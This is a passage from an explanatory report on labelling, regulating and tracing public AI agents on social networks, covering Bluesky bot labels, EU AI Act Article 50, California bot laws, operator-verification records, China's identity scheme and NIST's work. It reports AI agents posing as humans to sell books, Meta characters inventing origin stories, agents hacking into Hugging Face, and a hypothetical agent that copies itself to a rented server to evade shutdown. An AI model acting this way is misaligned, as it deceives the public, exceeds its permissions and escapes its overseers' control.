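| A group of bots posing as a nurse, a father and others | None | They chatted with each other to create a false community and help sell AI-generated books |
| Curation Lab | Bot label | It posted formulaic criticism of strangers' art every two minutes, while its website sold digital passes |
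| ComradeClaw | "Autonomous bot" in its profile, but no label | Tools that check for the label miss it |

Curation Lab truthfully told Bluesky users that it was automated. It also criticised the lighting in a famous photographer's portrait of Frida Kahlo. A disclosure about money would have helped people understand its purpose, but they would still have had to put up with its comments. X's ban on unsolicited replies addresses unwanted comments more directly than any label.

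ComradeClaw should be the easiest to fix, because its operator evidently didn't mind people knowing. Bluesky's label is a separate profile field that software can read, and the operator has to set it only once.

Operators who want to hide are harder to deal with. In another post, astral100 describes what happened when a Bluesky user asked several suspected bots to add the label. Of the three results it lists, one account complied within hours and two did not. One of those two was an invented woman with more than 5,000 followers. The user had checked public data on the other account that did not comply, and found that it often liked a post, followed its author and replied within the same second. This is good evidence that software was posting but, as with MJ Rathbun, it doesn't show who directed the software.

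The same post argues that labels can be a disadvantage. Bluesky suspended Amebo, a labelled bot that answered questions about a conference, on its first day, while the two unlabelled accounts stayed up. Bluesky later restored Amebo's account. It had given no reason for the suspension, so this one case can't show that the label caused it. But Astral is right that an operator has little reason to label an account if the label attracts attention and leaving it off has no consequences. Instagram's limits on unlabelled profiles change that incentive if its detection works.

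### Meta's AI characters

Meta's own AI characters show that an accurately labeled account can still mislead people about itself. Their profiles labeled them as AI managed by Meta, but one of them, Liv, presented itself as a Black queer mother of two. Meta launched the characters in 2023 and deleted the remaining ones in January 2025, after users noticed them and objected.

The characters gave unreliable answers when people asked where they came from. Liv told Karen Attiah, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, that the team behind it included no Black people, though the model had no reliable information about the team. Another character, Grandpa Brian, gave CNN a false story about its origins and then said it was false.

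An AI label doesn't correct misleading details elsewhere in a profile. People who read Liv's label should have known that Liv had no children, but they might still have assumed that its stories came from somebody's real experience. Operators should therefore write the facts about an agent's origins themselves and have the agent refer people to that account, because an agent that improvises an answer may invent one that suits its persona.

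### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The main European rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. A set of amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed other parts of the Act. As Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains, Article 50 kept its date, apart from a short extension for marking the output of older systems. Three of its duties matter for a public agent:

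| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know that they are interacting with AI | Provider | August 2, 2026 |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Provider | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose that AI made a deep fake, or a published text on a matter of public interest | Deployer | August 2, 2026 |

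A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and releases it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. One company can be both, as xAI appears to be with Grok.

The Commission's guidelines list bots on social networks among the systems whose providers must tell people they are dealing with an AI. Each person must be told by their first interaction, and a single prominent notice is usually enough. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant". X's "Automated" label appears on the profile, so someone who meets the agent in a thread could miss it. An operator would be safer if the agent also said it was an AI in its first reply to each person.

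Providers needn't tell people they are dealing with AI if that is already obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. There must be almost no doubt that the system is AI, and a provider can't rely on the exception if the public, including children, can use the system. Void's polite, robotic writing style probably wouldn't be enough to qualify for the exception.

Under the guidelines, an AI agent should also disclose who it acts for. Article 50 itself requires only that people be told they are interacting with AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means, so it is unclear whether an operator who labels an agent as AI but stays anonymous breaks the law.

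A hobbyist's position is also uncertain. The Act exempts deployers who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, but this exemption doesn't cover providers. The developer of a free framework may have no duty under Article 50 if the framework is only a component and not a complete AI system. If joining a model to the framework and naming the result makes the hobbyist a provider, the hobbyist has to tell people that the agent is AI. If the hobbyist is only a deployer, possibly nobody has to. The personal exemption also ends once someone regularly earns money from the activity, which could happen if the agent becomes popular.

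For posts about politics, health, public services and similar subjects, deployers can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and has to check the facts, and the exception no longer applies if AI substantially changes the text afterwards. Checking drafts only for racism and dangerous information, as Ayrey described doing, would probably not qualify. Whoever takes editorial responsibility should also publish their name or function and their contact details, so an operator who wants to drop the label has to give up some privacy.

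If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, its maker must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This rule applies to images, audio and video. It doesn't remove the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

Under the guidelines, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI system from a human don't have to disclose that it is an AI, provided the system is used only for scientific research. An experiment like the one in Zurich might therefore comply with Article 50, although research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

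Anyone can complain to the national authority if they think an operator has broken these rules. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies.

Article 50 doesn't require operators to disclose who profits from an agent or what it remembers, though consumer and data protection law may. It doesn't require a record of changes either. Providers have to keep telling people throughout a system's life that it is AI, but nothing more. The guidelines' closest advice on change is for voice systems. It recommends reminding people that they are talking to AI if the system's role changes during a conversation, but doesn't cover an agent whose manner changes over several months.

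### California's bot and companion-chatbot laws

California's bot law, which took effect in 2019, covers much less. According to the digest of the California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025), it forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity when the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message and so sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable under this law.

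The fake community on Bluesky might well have broken this law if it deceived people in California into buying books. MJ Rathbun's article would fall outside it, because the agent wasn't selling anything or trying to influence an election. The Zurich experiment probably would too, for the same reason. The law also defines a bot as an account where all or nearly all of the posts are not the result of a person. Ayrey chose among Truth Terminal's drafts, so he could argue that its posts were partly his.

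AB 410 would have closed most of these gaps. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 410* (2025), the bill would have required bots to disclose that they were bots before interacting with anyone, answer questions about their identity truthfully, and not pretend to be human. The requirement to answer truthfully would have been hard for characters like Liv to meet. The bill stalled in committee on August 29, 2025.

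A separate law, California's *SB 243*, covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake such a chatbot for a human, its operator must clearly disclose that it isn't one. The operator must also have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) lists the exclusions, which include customer service bots and characters that can only discuss the video game they appear in.

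It is unclear whether a public agent counts as a companion. Someone who talks to Penny every evening may have the kind of relationship the law describes. ZwillGen, a law firm, reads the law as covering any AI system that can serve a person's social or emotional needs, which might include many agents with a friendly persona. But the duties fall on whoever makes a "companion chatbot platform" available, and Penny's operator could argue that she runs one account on someone else's social network.

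SB 243 gives children extra protection. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, during long conversations, remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. An operator on a public network often won't know a user's age, so the child who asked the transport agent about a lost bus pass would probably get no reminder, even if the law covered that agent.

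On September 28, 2026, the governor of California signed another chatbot law, *AB 1609* (California Legislature, 2026), which deals with customer service chatbots. The rules therefore depend largely on what a chatbot is for, and an agent that changes its character may also change its purpose. A food-review bot that starts comforting lonely followers might become a companion chatbot without its operator noticing. If a companion chatbot slowly became possessive and started discouraging users from seeing their friends, its operator could still comply with SB 243's notice rules by continuing to remind users that it wasn't human.

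## Linking an account to a person who answers for it

A bot label shows that software runs an account, but not whose software it is. astral100 points out in *Who Gets to Say Stop?* that labels answer only the question "What is this?" If the transport-news agent falsely accused a bus driver of drinking on duty, the driver couldn't find out from the label whom to contact.

Labels may also make hidden bots harder to notice. Astral (2026) argues in *The Disclosure Paradox* that as honest agents adopt labels, people start to assume every unlabelled account is human, which helps spammers and propagandists. Astral gives no measurements, so the size of this effect is unknown.

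To find out who answers for a post, someone has to trace the post to an agent and then the agent to a person. Software can do most of the first step. The second is harder because someone has to verify the person's identity and decide who else may know it.

### Claimed, verified and responsive operators

In January 2026, Penny published *AI Agent Disclosure for ATProto*, which proposes a machine-readable record on each agent's account. The record must state that the account is an AI, who operates it and what it can do. The operator field is compulsory so that people have someone to contact if the agent misbehaves. But the proposal relies on honest self-reporting, so an operator could enter a stranger's name. Cloudseeding, a template for running Letta agents on Bluesky, also requires a responsible person's name and contact details.

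Penny later proposed three tiers for operators, according to astral100. The post doesn't define the top tier, so the last row gives the most natural reading:

| Tier | What has happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-claimed | The agent's record names an operator | Whether that person agreed, or exists |
| Operator-verified | The operator's account has replied to a message | The operator's legal name, and whether they still read messages |
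| Operator-responsive | The operator keeps answering when people write | Whether they will fix the problem |

On Bluesky, a labeler, an independent service that attaches labels to accounts, checks the operator an agent lists. It finds the operator's account in the agent's record, sends that account a direct message, and marks the agent as having a verified operator if it gets a reply. A reply shows that the account exists and receives messages, but another agent could have written it. X's rule that bots must link a human-managed account has a similar aim.

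Developers on Bluesky's network have also written a specification called automation-schema, which requires two matching records. The agent's record names the operator, the operator's record names the agent, and other software trusts the claim only if both exist. This stops people from naming a stranger as their agent's operator. Either side can end the link by deleting its record, which is useful after a sale but also lets an operator hide their connection to the agent after a harmful post. Labelers should therefore keep dated copies of the records.

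In *Toward a Voluntary Disclosure Spec*, astral100 opposes making such records compulsory, arguing that spammers would lie or open new accounts, so enforcement would fall mostly on honest agents with a history to lose. astral100, an AI agent, admits having a stake in this conclusion. The argument works well against a rule that only requires operators to fill in a form, but less well against one that requires a reply from the operator, which takes more effort to evade.

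### Agent identifiers and keys

Every Bluesky account has a decentralized identifier, which Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) define in *Who Governs the Machine?* as a globally unique identifier that others can verify cryptographically, without a central registry. Software signs each post with the identifier's private key, and anyone can check the signature with its public key. In a formal comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), astral100 (2026) explains that an agent can move to another host and keep its identifier, and that nobody can silently change its old posts without breaking the chain of signatures.

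A signature could show that a disputed screenshot is genuine. It proves that someone with access to the private key made the post, but not who. A thief or buyer with the key can produce equally valid signatures.

Many agents don't have their own credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people often give agents their personal passwords, which makes it hard to tell whether the person or the agent acted. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the identity of its operator. The Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project on November 10, 2026, is meant to do for agents roughly what domain names and security certificates do for websites.

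### China's split-knowledge scheme

In June 2026, China released seven national standards for connecting AI agents, including how agents identify themselves, according to Li (2026), in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a national system that links an agent to a verified person without telling any business who that person is. For an individual operator, it works like this:

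1. The operator opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's main planning agency. The app sends them to the Ministry of Public Security, which verifies their identity, partly by scanning their face.
2. The ministry confirms to SIC that the person is real and sends a reference number. It gives every other service a different number for the same person, so SIC can't use the number to follow them elsewhere.
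3. SIC issues the person a decentralized identifier, still without knowing their name.
4. The operator installs SIC's connector on the machine that runs the agent. SIC registers the agent's public key and issues a credential linking it to the person's identifier. The private key stays with the agent.
5. When the agent uses a service that demands accountability, the connector produces a fresh proof that the agent has a verified person behind it. The service checks the proof and keeps a copy.

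The operator goes through the identity check only once and can then link as many agents as they like. No single party has enough information to name the person behind an agent:

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Reference number and true name | Any record of the agent |
| SIC | Reference number, the person's identifier, and the agent's key and address | The name |
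| China's internet registry | The agent's address and public key | Any link to a person |
| A service the agent uses | The agent's address and saved proofs | The reference number and the name |

To find an agent's operator, a legal authority first orders SIC to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to say whose number it is. Only that authority ever has both pieces of information, so a thief who breaks into one agency can't match agents to names.

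The separation depends on law and organisation, and no technical barrier would stop an improper request. He and colleagues acknowledge that both agencies belong to the same state, which can compel them. Law-enforcement authorities may request a trace, and the ministry that holds the names also runs the police, so the separation is weaker than it looks in the table. The system doesn't notify people when an authority identifies them, and no oversight body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check for abuse.

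The scheme also covers less than its name suggests, because joining is voluntary under present law and services can accept agents without a proof. If the transport agent posted its accusation on a network that didn't require a proof, the scheme would have no record of the post.

He and colleagues published their description before the system's launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no data on how the system works in practice. Several of them work for the institutions that run the system, and He heads a company with a stake in the venture that operates it. They are unusually frank about the system's weaknesses, but outsiders can't reproduce it to check their claims.

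### Where NIST's initiative stands

The United States has no comparable system. In August 2026, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified way across its agencies to establish an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). NIST is working on standards and guidance, but its work on identity is at an early stage:

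| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February 5 | NIST publishes a concept paper on agent identity |
| February 17 | It launches the AI Agent Standards Initiative |
| April 2 | Comments on the concept paper close |
| August 27 | A blog post describes common mistakes and promises further publications |
| October 27 | A second post covers design principles for managing agents' identities |
| November 10 | A conference talk still describes the demonstration project as planned |

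The initiative covers security and interoperability as well as identity, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). NIST's concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists mostly of questions, such as whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or change with its task, and whether to tie identity to hardware, software or an organisation. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

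NIST's project may not help people who meet public agents, even once it is finished. It covers agents inside companies and for now leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources", such as a stranger's agent on Bluesky. In the comment to NIST, astral100 asked for at least one test case on an open network and counted more than 40 autonomous agents on Bluesky's protocol alone.

NIST recognises part of the problem in its August post. A company that receives a message from a consumer's agent has little or no control over the agent's identity and may not be able to tell the agent from a person.

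### Anonymity and traceability

According to He et al., operators have reason to stay anonymous because they risk harassment or punishment for dissent, and because platforms can exploit their identities commercially. A large company can give its office address and have its press department handle complaints, but a person running one agent from home can't.

Work by He and colleagues compares traceability with three other ways of holding agents accountable: watching what they do, giving them public reputations and restricting their actions. All three can reduce harm, but a victim who wants compensation still needs a defendant, whom traceability can help identify. According to Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions made a related request to NIST for records that let organisations reconstruct a failure and distinguish what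 a person intended from what the agent did.

Traceability might also make operators more careful. Take the earlier example of a $25 weekly check that prevents a 1 in 100 chance of $10,000 of damage. If $q$ is the probability that a victim finds the operator and wins full compensation, checking saves the operator money only if

$$25 < q \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000, \quad\text{so}\quad q > 0.25.$$

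An operator who cares only about money and thinks victims have a one in ten chance of successfully suing will skip the check, even though it prevents harm worth four times its cost. Most operators have other motives too, but the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun had little to fear from a lawsuit.

Holding a verified name in escrow until a legal authority demands it is an attractive compromise. It would protect hobbyists from angry readers and also help the baker whom a hobbyist's agent accused of fraud. A court order might now get her only a disposable email address, but with the name in escrow it would lead her to a person.

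She would still need a lawyer and might wait months while the post stayed up. A responsive operator could deal with her complaint the same day without revealing a name, so a contact address is useful even when a court can identify the operator. The person the court finds may also be a stand-in who sold their identity. He and colleagues expect a market in verified identities, as has happened with other real-name systems. Checking each person only once makes such sales easier, because one stand-in can link any number of agents to their identity.

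The compromise is much worse for dissidents, since the state they criticise may control the courts and the agencies that hold their names. He and his colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy such a scheme where courts don't credibly constrain the authority that traces people. They leave open whether China's courts provide that constraint.

He et al. discuss two alternatives. With a European-style digital wallet, users decide what to reveal each time, so an operator who has harmed someone can choose to reveal nothing. A threshold scheme encrypts the name so that, for example, three out of five key holders must cooperate to recover it. This protects better against abuse, as He et al. concede. But a government that appoints all five key holders can still pressure them, and a legitimate trace fails if fewer than three are available.

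If countries with independent courts refuse tracing requests from countries without them, they protect dissidents abroad but also leave some genuine victims there without a remedy.

Identification on legal demand therefore seems reasonable where courts are independent but dangerous elsewhere. Even with independent courts, it would be excessive for every hobbyist's agent. A responsive contact is enough for a bot that posts bus times to fifty followers. The case for a verified name in escrow is stronger for agents that accuse people, promote investments or have large audiences.

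### Agents that slip through

An agent can run on someone's computer without appearing in any registry. NIST notes that such agents often use their owner's account, so their actions look like the owner's. A platform could require proof of an operator from every declared agent, but an agent that passed for a person would avoid the requirement. Requiring proof from every account would catch more agents but would also end anonymity for people.

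An operator can also sell an account along with its private key. The identifier then stays valid, and every signature still verifies. In China's scheme, a trace could lead to the seller if nobody had cancelled the credential. The buyer may also get the agent's notes about strangers. In a comment to NIST, astral100 asks who should own these memories after a transfer. The seller should delete the notes before the transfer unless the people described in them agree to it.

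An agent that can fill in forms might open an account for itself or for another agent. Under automation-schema, the new account could name the first agent as its operator, and the first agent could confirm this. The two records would match even though neither named a person, so a labeler would have to follow the chain until it reached a person. China's scheme requires a face scan, which prevents an agent from registering as a person. But sub-agents that use the same connector share the main agent's key, so a trace could identify the owner but not which agent had acted.

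Operators may die, lose interest or forget that an agent is running. If an agent's credentials expired after, say, 90 days unless the operator renewed them, an abandoned agent would eventually lose access to services that require them. The operator would have to renew them personally, because an agent that could renew its own credentials could keep its access indefinitely. Operators could also name a successor with the power to shut the agent down.

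Expiry would do little about an agent that avoids these services and pays its own bills. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) imagines "Lucy", an agent that copies itself to a rented server and controls its own cryptocurrency wallet. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, says nobody has documented such an agent, though current technology would allow one. He contrasts Lucy with the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California knew those agents belonged to OpenAI and sued the company on November 16, 2026.

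In Lucy's case, there might be nobody to sue, but the agent would still depend on companies that could stop it. A hosting company could switch off the server, a platform could close the account, and if the agent used a closed model, the model's provider could cut off access. These companies wouldn't need to know where the agent came from, but somebody would have to tell them about it, and they would have to act on the complaint. Copies on other servers might survive, and stopping the agent wouldn't compensate anyone it had already harmed.

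### What identity should attach to

An agent can get a new model in March, a new persona file in June and an empty memory in September while its followers see the same name. Each possible basis for its identity has a drawback:

| Identity attaches to | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The model | Thousands of unrelated agents may share it |
| The persona file | Every edit creates a new agent, and anyone with a copy can run a double |
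| The memory store | It changes constantly, and the operator can copy or wipe it |
| The tools and permissions | Two agents can have the same ones, and an update can change them |
| The account and its key | The operator can sell them |
| The operator | One person may run many agents |

In the comment to NIST, astral100 argues that an agent's identity is inseparable from what it is authorised to do. An agent that can only read a network is very different from one that can post and send money, which is a good reason to disclose an agent's permissions. But if each change in permissions created a new identity, an operator could escape a bad record by adding a tool.

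Case describes the same fault in record systems. A version number that increases with every edit can lead software to treat one entity as many, even though it is still the same entity under the system's own rules. For example, if a registry identified Strix by a hash of its persona file, complaints about last week's version would no longer count against the current one.

For accountability, it makes most sense to attach identity to the account and keep a dated record of who operated it. The same record can include dated entries for the model, persona file, memory and permissions. This also suggests an answer to NIST's question about fixed or changing information, which is to keep the identifier fixed and update the details recorded with it.

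Suppose the bus users' group sells the transport account on July 1. In August, a driver discovers a June 20 post in which the agent falsely accused him of drinking. The group has to answer for the post, because it was running the agent at the time, but only the new owner can delete it. If the new owner leaves the accusation up after the driver complains, they have to answer for that decision, even if they have replaced the model, the persona file and the whole memory.
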